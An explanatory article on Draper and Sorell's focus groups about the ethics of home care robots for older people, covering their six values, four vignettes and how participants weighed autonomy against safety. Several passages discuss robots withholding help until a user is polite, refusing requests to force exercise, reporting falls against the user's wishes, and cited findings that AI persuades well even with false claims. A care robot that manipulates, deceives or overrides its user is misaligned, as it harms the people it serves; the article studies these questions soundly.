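# Draper and Sorell's focus groups on the ethics of care robots for older people in the UK, France and the Netherlands

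## What did the researchers ask, and whom?

Care robots are machines that help ill, disabled or frail people with daily tasks. Between 2011 and 2014 two ethicists, Heather Draper of the University of Birmingham and Tom Sorell of the University of Warwick, studied which values should guide the design of such robots for older people who live at home. They proposed six values and ranked autonomy highest. With colleagues, they then presented four invented stories about older people and their robots to 123 people in the UK, France and the Netherlands, to find out whether older people and those who care for them would reason as the two ethicists had.

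Much of the interest in care robots comes from a shortage of human care. Draper and Sorell note in *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2016), the main article on the study, that spending on home care in the UK fell by 19.4% between 2010/11 and 2013/14. Forecasters expected the number of people over 85 to grow by 18% between 2015 and 2020.

### The project and its robot

Draper and Sorell did this work as part of ACCOMPANY, a European robotics project that the University of Hertfordshire coordinated. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists the project under its full name, *Acceptable robotiCs COMPanions for AgeiNg Years*, with a cost of about €4.8 million over three years, of which the EU paid about €3.65 million.

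The engineers adapted a robot called Care-O-bot 3, which moves around the home and has one arm and a tray that doubles as a touch screen. It can fetch and carry household objects, remind its user of appointments, learn the user's routine, detect a fall and open a video link to the outside world. ACCOMPANY's *Project Final Report* lists several changes, including a height-adjustable tray (some people in wheelchairs could not use the old one) and a tablet that responds to how hard the user squeezes it. A partner in Siena designed an "empathic mask", a schematic face on the tablet that shows something like displeasure when the user is impatient.

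The project's intended users were mentally able older people who lived alone, were growing frail and a little forgetful, and might soon be unable to manage at home. They did not include people with dementia or heavy care needs.

In *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, the ethicists Sorell and Draper (2014) wrote that a care robot has what they call presence, the quality in a thing that stops a person feeling alone. For example, a familiar cuddly toy probably stops a child feeling alone in a room, while a bed probably does not. But they doubted that a large and expensive robot was the right way to provide presence. Alarms, video calls and simpler robots might together do as much good for far less money.

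### Six values, with autonomy first

If a robot companion was to be the answer for this user, Sorell and Draper argued, its design had to promote six things:

- Autonomy: being able to set one's own goals in life and choose the means to them.
- Independence: being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or material resources.
- Enablement: having the means to realise one's goals and choices, or having access to such means.
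- Safety: being readily able to avoid pain or harm.
- Privacy: being able to pursue one's goals and act on one's choices unobserved.
- Social connectedness: seeing friends and loved ones regularly, and having safe access to strangers of one's own choosing.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse, so Draper and Sorell give an example. Someone who chooses a sailor's life but can only lead it if a shipping company hires him is autonomous but not independent. Older people are often in a similar position, making their own decisions but relying on others to carry them out. Enablement has the least settled definition of the six values. The 2014 paper's definition overlaps a good deal with independence, and in the main article Draper and Sorell narrow it to the process of acquiring or regaining abilities needed for daily life.

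Sorell and Draper argue for putting autonomy first by comparing older people with younger adults. Nobody takes away a younger person's right to decide because she is forgetful or has lost mobility in an accident. Even if a middle-aged man depends on his daughter for meals and laundry, her disapproval does not settle whether he may have a relationship. The same is true of older people unless they are cognitively impaired. So the norms of ordinary adult life, including the right to make one's own mistakes, still apply in old age unless there is reason to suspend them. Sorell and Draper concede that isolation and physical decline might seem to be such reasons, but argue that a robot could compensate for both.

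Sorell and Draper think it a mistake to rank safety highest, even though a robot devoted to its user's wishes ought sometimes to disobey to save the user's life. They argue that most risks are survivable even when things go wrong. If an older person would rather have bruises for a week than stay seated or use a walker, others should not interfere, just as they would not with a 40-year-old. The user should therefore be able to switch off the robot's prompts to use a walking frame. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may not be minor at 90, but they still want a high bar for interference, because a cautious enough safety regime would leave users with very little autonomy.

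The ranking had exceptions from the start. A robot should not obey an order to drop its user from a high balcony (an example from Sharkey and Sharkey), if only because it could not tell whether the user was competent to make the request. It should break off a task if the user falls or the user's vital signs suddenly change. It may also sometimes have to report a fall to a carer or a medical centre against the user's wishes. Draper and Sorell defend the first two exceptions on grounds of autonomy, because death and sudden medical emergencies destroy or disrupt it. That defence fits the reporting of falls less well, since a person who is lying on the floor, fully conscious and telling the robot not to call anyone is still exercising autonomy. Draper and Sorell give no rule for when the robot should call anyway.

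The user's choices mostly take priority over the remaining values. A robot should not normally pass on information about its user or let anyone in without permission. If a bath overflows, the robot may cut off the water, but it should then ask the user, not an outsider, what to do next. Social connectedness is good when the user chooses the company; otherwise it can empower busybodies. Enablement is harder to settle, because rehabilitation often depends on a physiotherapist who coaxes and presses a reluctant patient. Sorell and Draper suggest that the answer may depend on what the user agreed to when the robot arrived.

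They also saw that people judge a helper by the role it fills. Care-O-bot could be a companion, rather like the paid companions of late eighteenth-century England, who were somewhere between friend and servant. It could be a servant, who does as the householder asks and is discreet about it, or it could resemble a nurse, who has her own views about how much help to give. These roles have different standards of conduct, so a single machine that fills all of them is subject to conflicting standards.

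Draper and Sorell consider the objection that their scheme is too individualistic, because it protects older people against their carers but leaves out the carers' hard work and sacrifice. On this view, perhaps older people should have less freedom to take risks as others give up more for them. They reply that the ACCOMPANY user is only moderately disabled, so the trade-off between autonomy and heavy dependence does not arise, and that in general the burden of proof falls on carers. This is a fair reply for moderately disabled users, but the objection would still stand for a user who needs much more help.

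Draper and Sorell had written down their six values before the focus groups met. The journal paper appeared afterwards, in March 2014, but Draper and Sorell (2012), a project report from October 2012 titled *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms*, already listed the same values with the same definitions. ACCOMPANY's final report places the focus groups in the project's fifteenth month, December 2012. The ranking of the values was a little less firm in the 2012 report, where Draper and Sorell held that autonomy should normally take priority but conceded that a definitive order is difficult to give.

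### Why ask older people and carers at all?

Draper and Sorell planned the ethics work in three phases. In the first, they drew up the value framework (the six values and their ranking) from the philosophical literature and the purposes of the robot. In the second, they collected the views of people who might use such a robot or work alongside one. In the third, they reconsidered the framework in light of those views. Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe this approach as empirical bioethics in *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People* (2014), a paper for a robotics conference in Sydney. In empirical bioethics, philosophical reasoning and evidence from the people concerned are each used to correct the other.

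The 2014 framework paper gives two reasons for using people's opinions to correct an ethical theory, even though most of those consulted may be wrong. First, the common sense of philosophers and engineers may be a poor guide to what older people need or prefer. Second, the framework puts users' autonomy first, and a designer who ignores what users say they want is not following that ranking. Sorell and Draper did not treat opinion as final, however. Earlier ACCOMPANY research had found that older people cared little about "co-learning", in which robot and user adapt to each other, but Sorell and Draper thought the feature might still be worth keeping for its benefits.

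For the second phase, the researchers wanted to know whether participants would appeal to the six values unprompted, whether they would put autonomy first, as the researchers had, and whether they would bring up values missing from the list. The researchers used stories rather than direct questions about values, because most people are not used to discussing values in the abstract. They chose groups over single interviews so that participants could react to one another.

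### The four stories

Marie is 78 and has leg ulcers that will heal better if she moves about. Her robot suggests several times a day that she walk to the window, but she ignores it, has it fetch her water, and tells the nurse that she is moving more. In the story, her autonomy and privacy conflict with her health and longer-term independence, since the robot has a record that would show she isn't telling the nurse the truth.

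Frank, who is 89, talks with one friend about fishing through the robot's screen, roughly once a month. His daughter fears that the friend will die and wants the robot to steer Frank towards an online fishing forum. He says he is too old to make new friends, so his autonomy conflicts with social connectedness.

Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. She shouts at her daughter, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her. Someone has programmed her robot to withhold help until she says please and thank you, and she wants that changed. This brings her autonomy into conflict with social connectedness, and also with her independence, because she needs the help to live alone.

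Louis is 75, falls about once a week and usually gets up with the robot's help. Recently he lay on the floor for hours, developed a bladder infection, and needed his daughters-in-law to take turns looking after him. They have taken away his walking sticks so that he has to use a frame, and they want the robot to alert them to every fall and to block the poker site on which he loses money. Autonomy, privacy, independence and safety are all at stake in this case.

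The 2012 report also contains draft questions for the group leaders to use after a period of open discussion, such as whether the robot should turn off Marie's television until she complies, whether the nurse may ask the robot for its data, and whether Frank's enjoying the forum would make his daughter's interference right. Some of the drafts are leading. One suggests that it is up to Nina whether she alienates her family, which encourages participants to favour autonomy, while another tells the leader to press the point that Louis's relatives have to nurse him when he is hurt. Draper and Sorell also told leaders to ask for reasons, point out inconsistencies between answers, and welcome values that were not on the list. It remains an open question whether stories written around six values could have shown that those values were the wrong ones.

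Draper and Sorell based the stories on what the finished ACCOMPANY system was meant to do, so the robot that participants judged was partly hypothetical. At the end of the project, according to its final report, the robot was still far from able to work on its own in an older person's daily life.

### The people

The team ran 21 focus groups at four centres. Each group contained one kind of participant: older people, informal carers (relatives, friends or neighbours who give unpaid care) or formal carers (paid and trained care workers or health professionals). The older participants were aged 62 to 95. The following totals come from the Sydney paper, in which Draper and colleagues give the size of every group.

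| Country | Older people | Informal carers | Formal carers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 3 groups, 19 people | 3 groups, 15 people | 3 groups, 18 people | 9 groups, 52 people |
| Netherlands | 2 groups, 10 people | 2 groups, 11 people | 2 groups, 14 people | 6 groups, 35 people |
| UK | 4 groups, 26 people | 1 group, 4 people | 1 group, 6 people | 6 groups, 36 people |
| Total | 9 groups, 55 people | 6 groups, 30 people | 6 groups, 38 people | 21 groups, 123 people |

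This is a large study for qualitative research, but its participants were unevenly spread. Nearly half of the older people were in the UK, while the UK's carers were only ten people in two groups. If British formal carers seem to differ from French ones, the reason could be the country or the particular six people in the room. Comparisons between countries are therefore weak. Comparisons between older people and carers across the whole sample are more reliable, although the categories overlap, because several of the older participants had once cared for someone themselves and some informal carers had previously been paid carers.

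Some groups were also smaller than planned. The 2012 report specified six to eight people in each, but eight of the 21 groups had fewer, and two of those had only three.

Most participants came from user panels that ACCOMPANY's partners had already set up, and 21 of the older people in the UK came from a separate pool, the Birmingham One Thousand Elders. None were chosen at random, and people who join a robotics project's panel are probably more ready than average to imagine a robot in the house. With a sample like this, Draper and Sorell are right not to count opinions or generalise from them.

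### From recordings to themes

The same local leaders ran every discussion at a given centre, in English, French or Dutch. Leaders at all the centres used a common topic guide and met beforehand to agree on how to use it. In *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, a paper for a 2014 London congress, Draper, Sorell and colleagues name two difficulties that a topic guide does not remove: nuances of French and Dutch had to be preserved in an English write-up, and the three countries provide and pay for care differently, which may affect what people expect from a robot or from a relative, such as a daughter.

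The team transcribed every discussion in full but could not afford to translate them all. It translated six, choosing one transcript that it considered representative of each kind of group in France and in the Netherlands. With the six from the UK, that made 12 transcripts in English. The two lead authors relied on French and Dutch colleagues to read the other nine, which came from six of the nine French groups and three of the six Dutch ones. These colleagues coded the transcripts in the original languages, looked for anything that contradicted the themes found so far, and translated quotations to illustrate them. Draper then went through the results with each coder.

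Coding here means labelling passages of a transcript so that similar remarks can be gathered and compared. The team combined two methods. In directed analysis, the coder looks for passages that match categories fixed in advance, in this case the six values. In framework analysis, devised by Ritchie and Spencer, the coder reads the transcripts several times, identifies themes, sorts the quotations by theme and maps how the themes connect. Using both methods let the team find any of the six values that were present and also notice themes outside them.

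The coders agreed to file under "autonomy" any remark that it was the householder's life, that people should respect her wishes, or that nobody should treat her like a child, although participants did not use the word themselves. That is a reasonable reading of what people meant, but it makes autonomy a very broad category, and its prominence in the results depends a good deal on that breadth.

The three papers differ slightly on who coded the English transcripts. According to the Sydney paper, Draper coded them and Sorell checked her work. According to the main article and the London paper, the two coded them independently. The main article reports a high degree of agreement but gives no figure. The difference matters because someone who checks another person's labels starts from that person's reading and is more likely to accept it. The Sydney paper's description may just be abridged.

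### Where the results appeared

Several publications report findings from these focus groups, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation. A project report of about 70 pages first brought the results together. The London paper covers only the older people's groups, and it omits privacy from its list of the framework's values, although its summary of Marie's story mentions privacy. The Sydney paper discusses four themes from all three kinds of group: older people's attitudes to technology, access to health information, whether robots can replace human carers, and the roles participants gave the robot.

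Draper and Sorell's *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (2014) is devoted to responses to Nina's story. Jenkins and Draper (2015) discuss how a robot affects relations between older people and their carers. In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?* (2016), Bedaf, Draper and colleagues consider, among other things, whether care robots might eventually make people less independent.

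Draper and Sorell (2014) set out what all this meant for the six values in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*, which they gave to the European Commission in October 2014, just after the project closed. The main article, published online in December 2016 and in print in 2017, develops their interpretation and is the fullest published account of what the participants said about each value.

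## How did participants settle conflicts between the older person and others?

Participants mostly treated the four stories as practical problems. They looked for ways in which Marie and her nurse, or Frank and his daughter, could agree, rather than asking which value should take priority. They often drew on care they had given or received. Draper and Sorell sort the answers into three strategies: working towards an agreement, giving the robot a role and applying the standards of that role, and supposing that the user had accepted certain terms before the robot arrived.

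### Coming to an agreement

Participants suggested many ways to get Frank to try the online fishing forum he had refused to join. An older participant in Birmingham wanted Frank's daughter to show him "just a taste" of it and stop if he didn't like it. An older Dutch participant would have let him try it a couple of times and then changed the robot's program back. Another in Birmingham thought the daughter could add the forum to the robot without comment, so that Frank might find it when he was alone. One Dutch participant disagreed with these approaches. When the group leader asked whether it would matter if Frank came to enjoy the forum, the participant replied that Frank's opinion still counted.

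According to Draper and Sorell, older people looked for compromises in which everyone conceded something, whereas informal carers relied on persuading the older person and formal carers spoke of negotiating. The published quotations support this contrast only weakly. The example of persuasion is a suggestion that the daughter pretend to press the wrong button, so that Frank sees the forum "by accident". Draper and Sorell attribute it to an informal carer, but the quotation's label identifies an older participant in France. Draper and colleagues print the same words with the same label in the London paper on the older people's groups, so the speaker was almost certainly an older person.

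The example of negotiation has a similar problem, because a Dutch formal carer and a Dutch older participant proposed much the same thing. The carer thought Marie should be able to shift the times of her walks, and the older participant suggested that she could tell the robot she was watching something and would walk in an hour and a half. The contrast between the groups may still hold across all 21 discussions, though the former carers among the older participants would have made it less clear.

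The groups differed more clearly over what should happen when no agreement was possible. Older people tended to think the older person's wishes should prevail, and informal carers expected to give in eventually. Formal carers accepted that they could not force anyone, but they conceded less. One in the UK would have given Louis something close to an ultimatum, telling him to let the robot report his falls or lose the support that kept him at home. Formal carers also tended to say that force was pointless because it would fail. Draper and colleagues observe in the Sydney paper that people who say this may think force is justified where it would work.

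Paternalism means interfering with people's choices for their own good. In Frank's case, participants accepted a kind that Draper and colleagues call autonomy-promoting paternalism. The pressure is limited, lasts for a limited time and is in the older person's interest, and he can resist it with some effort. It promotes autonomy because seeing the forum lets Frank make a better-informed choice, even if he then turns it down.

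This defence suits the "taste" better than the trick with the button, because Frank can decline a trial his daughter offers him but not one he takes for an accident. Draper and colleagues concede that some of the persuasion participants favoured came close to coercion, and they give this deception as an example. Draper and Sorell's own standard for persuasion between adults is stricter, since it requires the persuader to give reasons and to take the other person's reasons seriously. They use it to criticise "let's do it together", a common way of coaxing older people. Offering a woman an arm addresses her reason for avoiding the park if she is afraid of tripping, but offering to get wet with her doesn't if she dislikes walking in the rain. Pretending to press the button by accident also fails to address Frank's reason, which is that he is too old to make new friends.

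### Giving the robot a role

None of the stories specifies the robot's role, so participants supplied one. They most often treated it as a servant, healthcare worker or companion, the three roles Draper and Sorell had foreseen, and sometimes as just a machine.

Louis's online poker shows how participants used the robot's possible roles to settle conflicts. Many felt torn, because the money was his but debt could harm him. An older participant in Birmingham resolved this by comparing the robot to a nurse, whom nobody would expect to come in and say "Shall we have a game of poker?" If the robot is like a nurse, its programmers may block the poker site, because healthcare workers should not bring gambling into a patient's home. Louis would still be free to gamble by other means. A servant would open the site when told to, and Draper and colleagues suggest that poker might also be more acceptable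 from a companion. Participants in another Birmingham group described the robot as Louis's friend.

The robot's role settles a conflict only for people who already agree on that role, and participants did not. Draper and Sorell found no consistent choice of role within groups, or even by the same person from one story to the next. In the dispute between Louis and his daughters-in-law, someone who wants the site blocked can call the robot a nurse and someone who wants it open can call it a servant, so they would still disagree, but about the robot's role.

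Agreeing on the robot's role may not settle the conflict between Louis's wishes and his welfare either. In one French group of informal carers, a participant asked whether the robot was a household appliance or a carer. Another replied that it was a carer, "not a Moulinex mixer". The first said that it should then do what the person it cares for asks, not what others ask. The second answered that it should also do what the person needs.

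Draper and colleagues explain why the healthcare role in particular doesn't remove this conflict. Patients may refuse any treatment but cannot insist on one that a professional thinks is wrong for them. This explains why a nurse-like robot need not offer poker, but it is a weaker argument for blocking the game. A nurse who would never suggest a game would not normally stop a patient from playing one he had found himself, as Louis had, and certainly not because his relatives asked.

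Participants also made an argument about Louis's money that did not depend on the robot's role. They did not think relatives could overrule his way of life to protect an inheritance. But they generally saw running into debt as socially irresponsible, and Draper and Sorell take this to justify limiting his stakes to what he can afford. This seems a better answer than the comparison with a nurse, because it addresses the actual harm and still lets him play his evening game.

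Draper and colleagues suggest that developers give each robot one clearly defined role, even if a home then needs several simpler robots. Users would know better what to expect, but someone would still have to decide whether Louis gets a robot that acts as a nurse or one that acts as a servant.

### Supposing a prior agreement

Other participants assumed that the user had accepted the robot's behaviour in advance. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said a Dutch older participant, who thought Marie therefore had to accept what it did. A French older participant compared ignoring the robot to seeing a doctor and then not taking the medicine. Participants who made this assumption could regard the robot as a servant and still limit what its user might order it to do. They could also claim to respect Marie's autonomy, since she would be keeping an agreement she had made.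 Many thought the authority paying for the robot could reasonably take it back if the user would not cooperate.

The stories don't mention any agreement attached to having the robot, but participants imagined different ones. A British older participant thought that Marie should give the robot "a little attention", provided nobody had told her to choose between the robot and a care home. A British informal carer, discussing Louis, wanted users to sign that they were taking the robot instead of going into a care home. The older participant thought the agreement was binding because Marie had been free to refuse, but users would be less free to refuse the informal carer's version because the alternative was a care home.

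In the London paper, Draper and colleagues defend taking the robot away from an uncooperative user, provided that the robot's goals are reasonable and the user understood them beforehand. They argue that autonomy is compatible with having to make hard choices and live with the consequences. This is convincing when the robot is a convenience, but when it is all that keeps someone out of a care home, the threat of losing it is hard to distinguish from coercion. Agreements made in advance nevertheless became central to Draper and Sorell's proposals.

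### Did carers misjudge older people?

Both informal and formal carers expected older people to resist robots. A Dutch informal carer predicted that her father, if told to walk, would say "switch that device off", and a British formal carer said that elderly people are resistant to change. The older participants had misgivings, but they did not object to having a robot in the home. One thought that serving as an alarm and monitoring device was "a very good use" for a robot. Another wondered why anyone without a computer would get a robot when a computer was probably much cheaper. Draper and colleagues concluded in the Sydney paper that older people were more positive than carers expected, a finding consistent with earlier research.

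The carers may have been right about their own clients and parents, who had not volunteered for a robotics project's panel. But more recent evidence counts against the stereotype. In *User Engagement and Feature Preferences in an AI-Powered mHealth Intervention*, Lalani, Siew and colleagues (2026) studied 151 American adults at risk of diabetes who had been offered an automated health app. The older adults opened it on more days than the younger ones. Their median age was 61, though, so the finding is weak evidence about people of Frank's age.

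A carer who expects an older person to be stubborn is less likely to ask why they are refusing, so pretending there was an accident starts to seem like the only option.

### Can only humans persuade?

All three kinds of group thought that robots should not replace human carers. Many participants also thought that robots could not replace them, because only a person can coax someone. A French formal carer said the difference between a carer and a machine would be that a professional can encourage someone and explain "again and again" why she has to get up and walk. Many assumed that a person would do the persuading on the robot's behalf. An informal carer saw an advantage in a machine that could work ten hours a day without minding. But others worried that a tireless robot would wear its user down, and Draper and Sorell concluded that a persuasive robot may be preferable to a persistent one.

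The doubt was reasonable for Care-O-bot, which could suggest a walk to the window or perhaps decline to fetch a drink, but could not argue the point. It no longer holds for machines in general, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which people exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader. On political questions, the AI systems moved opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 8 for elite competitive debaters and 7 for professional canvassers. In the last experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised an extra 21p per person, compared with 7p for canvassers from a fundraising firm.

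Much of that advantage came from speed. The AI systems sent nearly 300 words almost instantly, and when the researchers limited them to the length and pace of human messages, they did no better than debaters who had been coached to beat them. A robot that talks aloud would lose some of this advantage, though it might still be as persuasive as a trained debater. The human persuaders were also strangers to their listeners, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI may not outdo someone the listener knows and trusts, such as a daughter or a regular nurse. The effects also faded, with a shift of 13 points shrinking to 2 after five to ten months. Marie has to get up several times a day until her ulcers heal, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep her getting up.

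Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI systems urged people to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments this raised signing by almost 20 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue, which is roughly what the French carer meant by explaining, worked least well of eight approaches, although the differences were small. The increase in signing was also mostly among people who already supported the cause. Marie may be like them, if she accepts that walking would help her but is put off by pain and fear, whereas Frank is not, because he doesn't want new friends.

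*Never say never* (Vonschallen, Häusler and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the focus groups' stories, but it is also one of the weakest. An older version of ChatGPT played a robot trying to get an elderly patient to physiotherapy. The patient was a script with four fixed replies, ranging from not being in the mood to possibly having the flu. In the basic version, the AI system asked why the patient was reluctant, suggested adapting the session for knee pain, and proposed postponing it when the patient mentioned flu. This is close to the negotiation that focus group participants thought only a human could manage. But the researchers measured persuasiveness by asking 27 observers to rate some of the dialogues, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would persuade a real patient.

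Studies of exercise itself have had mixed results. Silacci, Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for promoting physical activity*, reviewed 13 studies of conversational AI and found little evidence of a lasting effect on measured activity. In a six-month trial with young adults, people paired with a human partner walked more than those paired with an AI one. Research in this field has largely overlooked older adults. However, Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program*, found that an app was no less effective than human coaches on a combined measure of weight, activity and blood sugar. The app used tracking and well-timed notifications rather than conversation, so a machine may not need to argue like a carer to change what people do.

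Participants also had little reason to consider how well a machine might persuade people with false claims. In the experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and that people could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. The participants who would have let Frank's daughter use a little trickery were imagining a relative at his side with a tablet, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would have let a robot do the same if it could argue with him all day.

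## Which values did participants put first?

Participants usually put autonomy first. When an older person's choices conflicted with another value, participants tended to favor the person's choices. But in some cases where the person risked serious harm, many thought safety should prevail.

Draper and Sorell inferred this order from what participants said about the stories, considering how strongly people spoke and how often similar remarks came up in each kind of group. They did not ask participants to rank the six values, and they did not count how many people held each view. This method cannot produce an exact ranking, and the place of safety shifts a little within the main article. In one passage, protection from serious harm is "close in importance" to autonomy, while in the conclusion safety sometimes outweighs it.

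All three kinds of participant agreed that age alone is no reason to take decisions away from people, but they made an exception for those who were losing their mental abilities. Some formal carers could also imagine a robot acting against the wishes of a mentally able user, usually for safety.

### Louis's falls

Participants most clearly put safety ahead of autonomy when discussing the story of Louis, who falls about once a week and doesn't want his daughters-in-law rushing round each time. The predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Participants sympathised with him, since he can usually get up, so most favoured an alert that he could delay but not switch off. He could choose, within narrow limits, how long the robot waited and perhaps whom it called.

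Participants did not agree on how long the robot should wait before raising an alarm. A Dutch formal carer suggested raising it after Louis had stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Others spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm without help. A longer delay would leave Louis more control. An alarm after ten minutes would have spared him the hours on the floor that led to his bladder infection, but it might also bring relatives round when he was only slow to get up.

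Participants found it odd that a robot carer could be in the room and do nothing. In the London paper, Draper and colleagues report that the older participants generally expected the robot to be a safety net, calling either a relative or a call centre. But people without a robot can often keep a fall private, and Draper and Sorell acknowledge that losing this control might put some people off having one.

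Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, found that some participants in all three kinds of group wanted the alert for the sake of Louis's relatives as well as Louis himself. An older participant in Birmingham listed the food, cleaning and laundry that the daughters-in-law provide and thought Louis owed them something in return. A Dutch formal carer said the family could tell Louis that they would stop looking after him if he refused. This makes the result harder to interpret, because participants may have overruled Louis to keep him safe or to spare other people from having to nurse him if he got hurt. A story about a man with no family might have separated the two reasons.

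Jenkins and Draper argue that carers' interests sometimes come first. For example, they think relatives' interest in not inheriting debts should outweigh an older person's interest in playing online poker.

Participants sympathised with the daughters-in-law but did not think they should have authority over Louis. Most thought they should have consulted a doctor or other professional before replacing his walking sticks with a frame. Participants in all three kinds of group also often said that his sons should deal with him, although the daughters-in-law do the caring. Some gave practical reasons: a son could lift him more easily, would be less embarrassed to find him naked after a fall in the shower, and might have more influence over him. Jenkins and Draper think the main reason is that the sons are his blood relatives, but they would like to see the story tested with the sexes reversed.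 Until someone does that, it is hard to tell whether participants favoured blood relatives or men.

Louis's story is also the only one of the four in which safety and autonomy clearly conflict. In two of the others, safety was a reason for the robot to obey. Participants feared that Marie would become dehydrated if it refused to fetch her water, and that Nina might come to harm if it ignored her. The evidence that participants put safety above autonomy therefore largely concerns falls.

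### Reminders, habits and independence

Participants' views of enablement depended on what the robot was meant to change. They welcomed reminders to take medicine. Draper and colleagues suggest this was probably because reminders help people carry out their own plans without choosing those plans for them. Participants still worried about nagging. A British informal carer would have accepted a gentle reminder after 40 minutes, but not one every five minutes like a car's seat-belt warning.

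Using the robot to get people moving, or to stop them smoking, drinking or eating badly, was more controversial, since other adults are free to take risks with their health. One older participant in Hertfordshire, who had spent four months in a chair, wanted the robot to be more forthright with Marie, because it takes a lot of persuasion to get up when you know it will hurt. Another, in Birmingham, objected that the robot could not know whether Marie's leg was worse that day or whether she had a hangover. Some disliked the idea of it turning off her television, or blocking the screen, until she put her leg up. They were happy for a person to coax her, so much of the resistance was to a machine pressuring her.

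Bedaf and colleagues used the discussions of Marie to ask whether a robot may disobey its user in order to keep her active. Most older participants thought the user should always stay in control. Bedaf and colleagues point out that a robot that always obeys could widen the user's "care gap", the difference between what she can do for herself and what living at home requires of her. If the robot fetches every drink for Marie, it fills the gap for now, but she could lose abilities that she no longer uses.

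Participants were inconsistent about who should control the robot. Older people said the user should always be in charge, but also that anyone who had agreed to have a robot should put up with its nagging. Professional carers agreed that the user should be in charge, but made exceptions for safety. Bedaf and colleagues conclude that a robot that refused to fetch Marie's water would eventually have to fetch it, in which case she would only have to wait.

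Participants said little about independence, so it would be too strong to say that they weighed it against autonomy and chose autonomy. According to Bedaf and colleagues' list of topics, independence did not come up in any of the older people's discussions of Marie, although the researchers also write that every group discussed the tension between the two values. Carers did raise it. A French formal carer had clients who expected her to do things for them because they were paying, and she would answer that they were paying for help in doing things themselves.

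The same paper gives the number of participants as 122, one fewer than the other papers. Unlike them, it also reports that one member of the Dutch older people's groups was 42 and had an illness that caused difficulties similar to those of the older participants.

### Nina's rudeness

Participants were especially uneasy when the robot seemed to be changing someone's character. In one story, a robot withholds help from Nina when she is rude, as she has been to her daughter and cleaners since her stroke. Draper and Sorell say in their paper on this story that they deliberately left open whether she can control her rudeness.

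Many participants suspected that Nina couldn't control her rudeness. In that case, they thought, her daughter and carers should be tolerant and the robot should do as she asked. But a Dutch formal carer noticed that Nina manages to be polite to her friends, which suggests that she can control it.

Participants disagreed about what should happen if she could. Some supported the robot's programming for her own good, because carers would stay and her daughter might visit more often. Others thought rudeness was wrong even towards a machine, and one older British participant would have kept the program permanently. A participant in Birmingham objected that a robot should not treat a seventy-year-old like a naughty child. A French participant thought a daughter who disliked her mother's behaviour could visit less.

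Several people distinguished the cleaners, who have a right to respect, from the robot, which has no feelings to hurt. A Dutch formal carer thought the robot would be ideal for getting rid of aggression. Another concern was safety, since the robot might mistake an urgent request for a rude one.

Draper and colleagues report that Dutch older people were more willing than British and French ones to have the robot encourage politeness. But only ten Dutch older people took part, in two groups, and they did not all agree. Not all Dutch carers shared this view either. One formal carer said it was Nina's choice and that nobody should use a robot "to change the behaviour of an adult woman". Bedaf and colleagues found no major differences between the three countries in responses to Marie's story.

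Draper and Sorell reply to those who would leave Nina alone that if she cannot control her rudeness, it does not express her autonomy, so respect for autonomy is no reason to tolerate it, especially when it harms others. Her daughter is in the worst position because she is less free to leave than a cleaner, who can resign. They are right about autonomy, but this doesn't show that the robot should withhold help. Participants who thought Nina couldn't help being rude seem to have been asking for compassion, and a robot that waits for politeness she can't manage will leave her without help.

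Draper and Sorell base their positive argument on rehabilitation. Sick people are excused from some ordinary duties, such as working or being polite, but in return they should cooperate with efforts to help them recover. A physiotherapist may cause a patient discomfort on the principle of "no gain without pain" if the treatment does more good than harm, the therapist minimises the harm, and the patient has agreed to the aim and the method. Draper and Sorell argue that a machine may do the same with the same safeguards. A care robot is meant to help its user recover and stay independent, so it should follow the plan she agreed to even when she wants something else at that moment. The plan could include relearning ordinary courtesy.

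Draper and Sorell call enforcing manners more controversial than physiotherapy, and suggest that Nina's daughter and cleaners should perhaps stand up for themselves instead of leaving it to the robot. Consent is the larger difficulty. Draper and Sorell assume that the user knew about the robot's functions and accepted them before it arrived, but Nina's story doesn't say so, and she is now demanding a change to the program. If she hasn't agreed, the comparison with physiotherapy fails on their own terms. They add that her agreement might be unnecessary if she lacked the capacity to give it, though a patient who doesn't understand the reason for her discomfort may suffer more from it.

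In *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* (2023), Elder calls their position "a kind of therapeutic paternalism" and doubts that it suits every patient. Correcting Nina may do little good if she has long treated her daughter badly or has poor short-term memory. The argument also doesn't fit someone in a hospice, who will not return to wider society. Elder would rather start from the relationship between Nina and her daughter than from Nina's autonomy.

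Confucian philosophers have written a great deal about filial piety, the duty to care for one's parents. Elder stresses that this duty does not require obedience. In one classic story, the sage-king Shun marries without asking his abusive parents, because their refusal would have made him bitter and less able to care for them. Children also have a duty to object, gently and respectfully, when their parents do wrong, partly for the sake of the parents' own character. On this view, a robot might insist on politeness, or object when Nina insults her daughter, to protect the affection between them. It might also take over tasks that cause quarrels, such as reminding a reluctant parent to take medicine. But Elder wants the choice to depend on the family, since a relative may succeed where a robot would seem patronising.

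This approach gives more weight to the daughter than the rehabilitation argument does, and it also covers patients who will never recover. But Elder's practical objection still applies, because if Nina's habits are too ingrained for therapy, a robot's rebukes may not save her relationship with her daughter either. Elder's example of a rebuke, "that's not nice!", is also just what participants meant when they complained about treating an older woman like a child.

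### Who may see what the robot records?

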